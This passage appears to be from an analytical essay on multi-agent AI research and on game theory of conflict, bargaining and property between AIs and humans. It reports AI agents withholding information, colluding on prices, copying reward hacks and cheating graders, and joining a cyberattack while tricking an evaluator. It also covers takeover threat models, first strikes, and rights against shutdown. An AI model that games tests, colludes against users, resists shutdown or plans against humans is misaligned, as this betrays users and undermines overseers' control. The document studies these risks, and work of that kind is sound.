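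Teams of agents are fairly well suited to web research. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of an open Qwen model through a shared store of findings and gave them 100 difficult research questions. Each copy answered more accurately as the team grew, up to about five members, and needed fewer searches because it could use the others' work. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that when larger open models took exam-style tests, their accuracy on reasoning questions fell sharply once a team grew past its best size. Small models did worse with every agent added. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone proposing a team of agents to deal directly with customers or other users should have to show that it is better than a single agent.

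Teams can also fail because their members don't help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. They told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, and agents lost nothing by sharing information. A simple program that asked for what it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and teams of OpenAI's o3 only 17%, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini.

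To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. Teams of o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when software answered every request, but 15% when software made every request and the agents only had to answer. So o3 was able to do the task but withheld information, although it gained nothing by withholding it.

Identical copies of o3 behaved like rivals, even when instructed to work for the group, which weakens the argument that copies will coordinate because they want the same thing. Either o3 had no stable goal for its copies to share, or each copy cared about its own score. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information, and more explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that were bad at the task. A developer could probably fix both problems in a stronger system, and would have a commercial reason to.

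### Working together against people

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues let language models set prices in a simulated market. The models charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and let it continue from there, prices rose. Small changes to the instructions also changed prices a lot.

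These agents benefited sellers at customers' expense, but this kind of coordination breaks down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22% with two patient agents and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing language models with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion, because the algorithm couldn't interpret the models' signals. Collusion may therefore be more likely in markets where every seller uses a similar model. These agents had no binding contracts. Such contracts worked well for Tewolde and colleagues, and would probably make larger cartels possible.

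Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without a common plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules were not to cheat and to report an impossible task.

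In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions, under which code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

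Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed acceptance.

Vaid then placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. In smaller tests, however, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared.

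This looks more like conformity than conspiracy, because the agents had no common aim against the user, and they could see in the record both a method that worked and a sign that the system allowed it. How agents respond depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

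Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and the group got the remaining 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

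Agents have also cooperated against people's wishes outside planned experiments. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to trick the system that was evaluating them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which a self-interested player would not do. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power, but they did gang up on a small scale, and Assadi's argument for peace depends on AIs being unable to do that.

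It is uncertain how far the agents persuaded one another. They exchanged tricks on a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks some may have found it by accident. It quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of bounds but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood suspects that training models to work with helper agents teaches them to copy their peers and follow their peers' requests, even when those peers are misaligned. Developers want agents to seek out and cooperate with their helpers, so they can't simply train the habit away.

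## Would an AI rather bargain than fight?

AIs that can act together might still decide that they would lose more than they gained from a war against people. The best-known argument of this kind is about wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. If both sides knew how a war would end, they could agree on that result in advance and avoid the destruction. Fearon showed that, under broad conditions, there is some deal that both sides should prefer to fighting, even when nobody knows who would win.

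Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 100, such as control of the world's power stations and computers. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would cost the AI 10 and humans 15. On average, war is then worth:

AI: 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

Humans: 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15

These add up to only 75, because the war destroys 25. Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 85, and humans the rest, is better for both than fighting. This range is as wide as the amount the war destroys.

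The AI in this example expects to gain from war, but it would gain more from a deal that gave it 70. So an expected gain isn't enough to explain a war between rational sides. We also have to explain why they didn't find such a deal or couldn't rely on it.

The result assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average outcome. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all political leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is also true of the paperclip maximiser, which values every tonne equally. But it is false of an AI that needs at least 90 of the 100 units to achieve its goal and has no use for less. Humans would never offer it more than 85, so it would do better to fight.

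The costs also have to be large enough relative to the prize. If the prize were worth 10,000 and the costs were still 10 and 15, the AI would accept no less than 6,990 and humans would offer no more than 7,015. Deals would still be possible, but a small misjudgement by either side could rule them all out.

A deal could still be bad for people. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose only 1 by fighting, it would expect 98 from war, so humans could hope to keep at most 2 in a deal. Fearon's argument is a reason to expect peace, but the terms depend on each side's chance of winning a war.

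### What can break the deal

As with the two AIs that had secret weapons, there may be no deal if the sides disagree about who would win. If humans believe their chance of winning is 60% when it is really 30%, they expect 45 from war, while the AI still wants at least 60. In this example, a deal is impossible if the two sides' estimates of the humans' chance differ by more than 25 percentage points, which is the total cost of the war as a share of the prize.

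They could avoid this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Russia was confident of its strength and made no real concessions. Fearon points out that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

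In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein argues that AIs and humans would be especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. They have never fought, nobody knows how to estimate those chances from scores on tests of AI ability, and weapons such as germs and poison gas may not affect an AI. Some people may also refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

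Even if the outcome of a conflict is hard to predict, both sides could be equally unsure and so agree on the odds. Goldstein answers that AIs and humans may reason from the same evidence in very different ways. A superintelligence would probably judge the odds better than people, but it would still have to convince them. If it had hidden some of its abilities to keep the advantage of surprise, that secrecy would make people overconfident.

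The two sides may also be able to make a deal when nobody can divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. If the AI must get either all 100 or nothing, each side prefers war to letting the other have it. Both could instead accept a lottery with a 70% chance for the AI, which would be worth 70 to the AI and 30 to humans. Mafia families reportedly avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. One side could also pay the other for the prize, as the United States paid France for Louisiana. Fearon therefore finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war than the others. The political scientist Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. The loser of a lottery, like the loser of the coin toss between two AIs, could still start a war.

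### When neither side can trust a promise

Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

A first-strike advantage can ruin a deal in the same way. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if humans do. The AI needs at least 75 to give up its chance of a surprise attack, and humans need at least 30, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Both would still prefer a 70–30 split to open war, but at least one side would be tempted to break any split. Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars. He finds no sign that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when they thought attacking first was a huge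 advantage. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

He considers changes in power more important. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.7 today but will soon be 0.95. War would then be worth 0.05 × 100 − 15 = −10 to humans, so the AI could demand everything and they would concede. If they fight now, they can expect 15. The AI could promise to leave them 20 forever, which would be better for both than fighting now, since the AI would keep 80 instead of the 60 it expects from war. But it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Humans therefore do better to attack while they still have a chance, and an AI that foresees this may attack first.

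Faster change makes the problem worse because the growing side has less time to make concessions. Suppose the prize is an income of 10 a year for ten years, and the AI's chance of winning a war jumps to 0.95 after one year. Before the jump, the AI can hand over at most 10, which is less than the 15 that humans expect from war. If the jump came after three years, the AI could hand over up to 30 before it and still keep 70.

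The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor for a similar reason. Goldstein expects AI to cause larger and faster shifts in power than these, because companies keep training models with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to improve other AIs. He suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, mainly by restricting how far AIs can improve other AIs.

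But a bargain over such limits is also a bargain over power, since an AI that accepts an off switch becomes easier to defeat, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, which gave a military advantage to whoever held them. An AI could solve the problem if it could bind its future self, perhaps by one of the methods proposed for deals between AIs. But people would have to be able to check that the method worked, and they would probably be worse at this than another AI.

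None of these problems makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is a matter of chance. If that is right, the model can show which conditions make a war between AIs and humans more likely, but it can't predict whether one will happen.

### Would a war stay limited?

If war did break out, both sides might still gain by limiting it. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do.

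Human enemies have often settled, without negotiating, on limits that both could easily recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on gas. They can also threaten to retaliate in kind, so a country that bombs its enemy's cities puts its own at risk. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. Today's models learn a great deal about human conventions of war in training, but an AI with nothing comparable to lose has less reason to follow them.

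He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing lists that match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. He also suggests designing AIs to be more like people, but this conflicts with his proposal for a wide variety of AI designs, which would make it harder for AIs to join forces. All of these ideas are speculative.

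### Why attacking looks like the best choice

Salib and Goldstein model the commitment problem as a simple game between two players, all AIs and all people. Each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking complete control of them, and AIs attack by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

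| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The AIs and humans face another prisoner's dilemma, with much more at stake. If humans attack, the AIs get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans, by the same reasoning. So both attack and get 1000 each, although they could have had 3000 each by ignoring each other.

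Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that fighting wastes some of them, and that it is better to strike than to be caught defending. They admit that a different game might fit the situation, such as one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore shows only what follows if both sides see their choices this way, not that war is likely.

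They do give reasons to think people would attack. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law lets it do so. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. The company would benefit from the replacement, but everyone would bear the risk of retaliation. Fearon deliberately left out wars in which the people who decide to fight don't suffer the harm. A company might therefore switch its AI off even when a deal would be good for humanity.

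Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for laws that would give it something to gain.

### A right not to be shut down

The obvious way to avoid war is to give AIs a right not to be switched off, deleted or given new goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans respect this right, at least most of the time, but still make the AIs work mainly for them. In their model, the AIs get a payoff of 1500 if they obey, compared with 1000 if they attack. Humans get 3500 if the AIs obey, compared with 3000 if humans leave them alone. Neither side gains by changing course, so there is no war.

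This peace keeps humans safe only while they exploit the AIs, because AIs that humans left alone would get a payoff of 5000 by attacking. People would be in more danger if they became kinder and stopped making the AIs work for them.

A modest change in the payoffs can also make the right fail. It works by transferring to the AIs some of the 5000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. The AIs must receive more than 1000, or they would rather fight, and humans must keep more than 3000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. A transfer of 1500 meets both conditions. But suppose a one-sided attack brings in 3999 instead of 5000. Attacking is still the best choice for both sides in the original game, but no transfer works. If humans give up 1000, they keep only 2999, and the AIs still gain nothing by obeying.

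Even when a deal would be better for the AIs than fighting, they may not trust humans to keep it. Every improvement in the AIs' treatment requires humans to give something up, so humans would be tempted to reverse it. If the AIs are growing stronger, humans also have a reason to attack before the AIs become too powerful. The AIs can foresee this and may attack first.

### How trade could change the best choice

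A contract in which both sides only promised not to attack wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Today no court would enforce that bargain for the AI, and the AI's owner could take whatever it earned, so they also propose giving AIs the right to own property and to sue.

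In their model, each trade brings both sides 3 if both keep the contract. If one breaks it, the court makes that side pay, and both end up with 2. Either side can attack at any time and take 5,000, but that ends the trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start. Trade makes both sides richer, whereas a right not to be shut down benefits the AI at humans' expense.

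This is also how Salib and Goldstein can answer Fearon's objection about the gunslingers. A gunslinger loses nothing when his opponent dies, so it makes no difference how often they meet, whereas a trading partner who attacks loses all the future trades.

But the side that attacks gets its 5000 at once, while the gains from trade arrive slowly. Salib and Goldstein ignore this and say that taking it into account would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the AI is very patient. If it values a gain one trade later at 0.999 of the same gain now, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 3000, so it should attack. With their numbers, trading beats attacking only if the discount factor is above 0.9994 per trade. If the two sides trade every day, the AI must value a gain next year at about 80% or more of the same gain today, which is plausible. If they trade once a year, it can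 hardly discount the future at all.

An AI that fears being switched off values future trade less, just as an impatient one does. If there is a one in 1,000 chance after each trade that humans will switch it off, it can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total. Bigger or growing gains from trade would make peace easier, but these illustrative figures show that rights would have to make the AI feel secure for a long time.

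Trade doesn't make peace the only stable result. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack than to go on trading and get nothing. The more future trade is worth, the less sure a side must be that the other won't attack. If future trade is worth 5,001, the AI should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%.

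Fearon thinks two sides that both want peace should easily settle a problem like this by talking. Salib and Goldstein are less confident, because each side may doubt that the other is rational or really values the trade. They see the law as a way for humans to show they mean to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Salib and Goldstein also note that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent, although this badly damaged the country's trade. The merchants were useful but could not defend themselves, and people might one day be in the same position.

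Trade also requires people to have something to sell. If they sell only resources, AIs lose this reason for peace once they have bought all the resources. After that, peace depends on AIs still buying human labour. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could make this worthwhile even for AIs that were better than humans at everything.

### AIs too strong to need a deal

Salib and Goldstein limit their result to AIs of moderate power, which could hurt people badly but would risk a lot by trying. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. A much stronger AI could win while losing almost nothing and might need nothing from people, so rights would make no difference to it. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." Goldstein's paper on war has the same limit, because the study of strategy doesn't explain conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills.

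Fearon's model gives the same result. If the AI is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, war gets it the whole 100, and no deal that leaves people anything can be better for it. Pessimists assume a superintelligence would be close to this position.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to prefer fighting to bargaining. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked before anyone could respond. People could make fighting less attractive with a device that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the device raises its losses from fighting from 10 to 40. War is then worth 55 to it instead of 85, so it could gain from deals that left people up to 45 instead of 15. But the device would protect people's share only if the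 AI believed it would go off. An AI that could find and disable the device first would have no reason to offer people more.

The most serious objection to their proposal is that rights could help a moderate AI become one of these stronger AIs. It could trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. By then, humans would have no hope of winning a war they might have won at the beginning.

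Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderate AI would attack as soon as it could, so at worst rights delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war more destructive for people. The trade-off is better the more likely war would be without rights. If war were certain and people would lose half the time, rights would reduce people's risk of losing as long as the chance of the AI outgrowing its need for people was below 50%. If war were only 40% likely, that limit would fall to 20%.

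They would lower this risk by attaching duties to the rights. AIs would have to get human approval before improving themselves, stay out of weapons and politics, and report how they used their computers. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had done no harm yet. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private. These limits fit Fearon's analysis well, since self-improvement and copying can suddenly shift the balance of power, and privacy makes it harder to judge who would win. But regulators would have to enforce them on an AI that may be better at hiding what it is doing than they are at detecting it.

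Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. Weak AIs couldn't do much harm with rights, and humans would be making a sacrifice by giving up the chance to exploit them, which would make the offer more believable. The main danger they see in acting early is that the rights might be hard to withdraw. They answer that if AIs did something terrible, such as attempting a takeover, people would unite to override the rights. But AIs could predict this too, and an AI that expected to lose its rights because of what another AI did would have less reason to rely on those rights.

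## Would stronger AIs respect what people own?

Bargaining protects people only while they can inflict heavy losses in a war, and pessimists doubt that they could do that to a superintelligence. People might still be safe without that power. Nearly everyone owns things that somebody stronger could easily take, but usually nobody does, because even most of the strong would be worse off if the strong took whatever they liked. Hanson and Assadi think powerful AIs would be in the same position, and would leave human property alone for the sake of their dealings with one another.

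### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson says he asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. Experts at a workshop would accept powerful robots, but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He compared robots to immigrants, arguing that a country gains from capable immigrants who obey the law and needn't care much what else they value, unless they might vote the law away or become unhappy enough to revolt.

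As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two can trade. Hanson thought that even later, when people would live like retirees abroad, they could do well for a very long time if the robots kept the peace with them through the same law the robots used among themselves. The universe would be so rich that people's "retirement income" should buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in it.

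He gave no reason to expect that robots would use the same law for both purposes. One online critic asked why young workers today don't kill pensioners and share out their savings. The young expect to be old one day, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise. AIs may not care about people and may find organising easy. They could even take people's savings legally. If AIs outnumbered people a thousand to one and had the vote, they could set land taxes so high that nobody could live on savings. A defender of property rights answered that another group could then do the same to the AIs that had voted for the tax. That answer works only if AIs expect to be vulnerable one day, as the young expect to be old.

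### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that stronger AIs would respect what people own, because an AI that robs people might be the next victim. He adds that even if the AI's own property stayed safe, others would work and invest less once they feared theft, so there would be less for it to buy. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that lasts because everybody expects everybody else to stick to it. If he is right, people don't have to be strong, popular or useful to keep what they own. His argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, therefore doesn't depend on AIs buying human labour.

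Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't, partly because they care about Alaskans but mostly, he thinks, because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He compares this with Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and took grain from peasants. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The seizures can't explain the whole decline, because Russia was fighting a civil war and had been badly weakened by a world war. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who produced the goods, which is different from robbing people who produce nothing.

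Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed this point. Alaskans do useful work and would fight back, and other Americans can imagine being in their place. None of this would necessarily be true of people living off their investments among much smarter AIs.

If AIs seized people's wealth and divided it in proportion to what each AI already had, they would gain on average only if the added risk of later losing everything was smaller than people's share of total wealth. For example, if people owned 2% of all wealth, each AI would become about 2% richer, but an added 5% chance of later losing everything would leave it about 3% worse off on average. If people owned half of all wealth, the AIs would double theirs and gain on average at any added risk below 50%. People would therefore be safer once they owned little, as Assadi expects they eventually will. They would be safer still if the seizure would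 damage the economy.

But the added risk could be close to zero. Filan suggested that AIs could agree to rob only those who do nothing useful, so every working AI would feel safe. Assadi replied that AIs will keep improving after they overtake people. He imagines three grades of AI, with the weakest still earning and saving wages. Eventually nobody will need the weakest grade, and it will have property but no job, like the people in this scenario. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to object when others rob the unemployed.

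Assadi thinks even the strongest AIs, which may never become obsolete, would have to worry about weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher pay for working under a threat. Filan answered that strong AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an advantage no human conqueror has had. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs could threaten to destroy whatever the strong ones hoped to steal. He also thinks an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so strong AIs that destroyed them might have to build them again.

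Much of this is guesswork, as Assadi sometimes admits. The argument is most believable for a period when AIs vary widely in ability and progress is rapid, because almost any AI could then expect to fall behind. Once progress stopped, the best AIs would no longer have to worry about stronger ones.

Humans already face a mild version of this situation. People who study AI risk expect far stronger beings to arrive, but Filan noted that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replied that this doesn't refute him, because animals don't respect one another's lives either and until recently hardly anyone had thought about how future AIs might judge them. He added that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian. The meat-eating is only weak evidence that expecting a stronger successor does not by itself make people much kinder to the weak, since few people believe that their diet will affect how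 AIs treat them.

### When conquerors took everything

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others who worry about AI point to advanced societies that robbed and killed weaker ones. Assadi told the podcast AXRP that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule.

The clearest exception Assadi knows is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many skills. Assadi says that when Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and deported most of the survivors, who gradually died out, though some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters remain. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap between the two societies and their never having shared a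 system of property. He expects AIs to develop gradually inside the human economy, working in the same organisations as people, but thinks a powerful society of AIs that appeared suddenly would be more likely to take what people own.

The history of the Cherokee is harder for Assadi to explain. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed far less land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a kind of "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokee took up modern farming, but President Andrew Jackson's government then broke its treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the later wars cost more.

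That may be so, but the cost he describes came from dealings with other outsiders. White Americans didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken next, and they kept buying land and investing. A society can evidently rob people it regards as outsiders for a long time without losing confidence in its own property rights. Even the Jefferson policy that Assadi calls rational would have left the Cherokee with only a small part of their land.

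Filan also concluded from the case that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of ever starting to seize human property, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat worrying, but he hopes AIs would police one another, as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land.

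### Three ways the protection could fail

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another property system. He considers three they might prefer: one where only a single superintelligence can own property, one where only those with superhuman skill at coordination can, and one where only AIs can.

A single superintelligence that could do everything for itself would have no one to fear and would not need an economy. This could happen if AIs improved their own software extremely quickly. The researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth study that possibility using a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Better software lets the same computers do more research, so if r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and progress explodes. If r is below 1,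 each doubling takes longer. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He expects r to be lower during an explosion, because there would be no time to build more chips or gather new data from the world. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

He also argues that AIs have uneven skills. At the start of 2026 they could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Such examples soon go out of date, but his argument requires only that the unevenness last long enough for AIs to build up property under human law while they and people still need one another.

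Some worry that AIs will coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights. Assadi responds by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or software even after years of study, yet Amazon doesn't steal his cart. This is good evidence that a gap in sophistication doesn't by itself lead to robbery. But Amazon and the man are both subject to a government stronger than either of them, and nobody has shown that the AIs would be subject to anything similar. Assadi also doubts that AIs will coordinate that well, because they would still struggle to read one another's networks and to trust an enforcer they had built together.

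He thinks AIs are unlikely to form a property system that excludes humans, because the world could divide in many other ways, such as into several alliances that each include both people and AIs. Most natural divisions never lead to war, and very few wars aim at extermination. He also finds today's models less alien than he finds many people. He thinks denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" an obvious division, as slavery did with slaves and their masters. After Haiti's former slaves won their war, their ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained.

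### A deal that leaves people out

Critics think AIs would settle on that division with or without rights. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that several AIs might want to avoid fighting over property, but argues that they could arrange this among themselves without including people, for instance by building a joint successor or fusing their minds. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) had drawn the same conclusion about Hanson's proposal. Dai thought that working to preserve human law for AIs to use would probably be futile.

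AIs might need law less for other reasons too. The University of Oxford lecture abstract *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) notes that people benefit from general rules because they can process only so much information, play favourites, and find it hard to organise in large numbers. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value the rule of law. They might judge each case separately, leaving people unable to rely on a general rule against theft.

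AIs could leave people out of their agreements without being very good at coordinating. Another critic of Hanson pointed to the European powers, which fought one another constantly but still divided Africa and much of Asia between them more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who trusted in the laws that kept the peace between European nations would have made a disastrous mistake. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay about people who expect their AI shares to make them extremely rich, applies the point to property. It grants that AIs might respect one another's belongings but says of humans, "We wouldn't be parties to their agreements." It adds that even an AI that obeyed contracts could probably trick people into signing everything away.

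In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that property might survive. He was talking about AIs that follow the rules their makers wrote for them, and he thought it obvious that nobody would get anything if AIs were misaligned.

Human help might not be worth much to a rival AI, either. One writer estimates that the computers used to train the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, even without superintelligence. If AIs made up most of the world's skilled workers and soldiers, and all preferred a world without human owners, it wouldn't help people much that the AIs belonged to rival companies.

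Defenders of the optimistic view object that people are building and training AIs inside human institutions, usually to serve a particular person or firm, whereas the Europeans came from overseas. That makes AIs less likely to unite against humans. How much less likely depends on how well developers shape what AIs want, and developers of misaligned AIs have by definition partly failed at this.

In their work on military juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin explain why large ruling groups can last without strong institutions. Members can't credibly promise to stop after throwing out one person, so each has reason to protect the others. The idea comes from their earlier paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), which found that under majority rule a group of three can be stable but a group of two generally cannot.

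Suppose three AIs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. All three survive, for the reason Assadi gives.

If people join the three AIs with a strength of 0.1, the AIs can remove them and stop, because removing one another would be as dangerous as before. The fear of being next protects the AIs from one another but doesn't protect people. People would be safe only if they were strong enough that removing them would endanger one of the AIs. With AIs of strength 4 and 5 and people at 2, the weaker AI would refuse to help remove people, because that would leave it alone with the stronger one.

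This example assumes that strengths are fixed, but Assadi's AIs expect theirs to change. In ten years, an AI that is indispensable today may be as weak as people are, so it already has some reason to object. It would lose that reason if the AIs could make a binding promise to take only from people. In the earlier arithmetic, where people own 2% of all wealth, an agreement that cut the added risk of being next from 5% to 1% would turn a 3% loss into a 1% gain.

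Better coordination would therefore keep AIs from fighting one another, but it would also remove what Assadi considers their main reason to live in peace with people and respect their property. People would benefit from the AIs' coordination skills only if the AIs also used them to make promises to people. AIs will do that if they want something that people can refuse to give them.

### What a lone ruler would take

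In Thompson's model, the superintelligence needs something that people own. His example is a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and weakens that position step by step.

At first a government can still punish the AI, but this deters theft only if people would carry out the punishment. If a theft costs them 50 and punishing it costs 40, they will punish it, so the AI is better off buying its zinc. If punishing costs 60, they will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. An AI could exploit this by stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing, although a government that expected many such thefts might punish one at a loss to discourage the rest.

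In the next case, people's only protection is that they can escape to a rival AI's territory. If the AIs agreed not to take in one another's refugees, people would have nowhere to go, so here too coordination among AIs would be bad for people.

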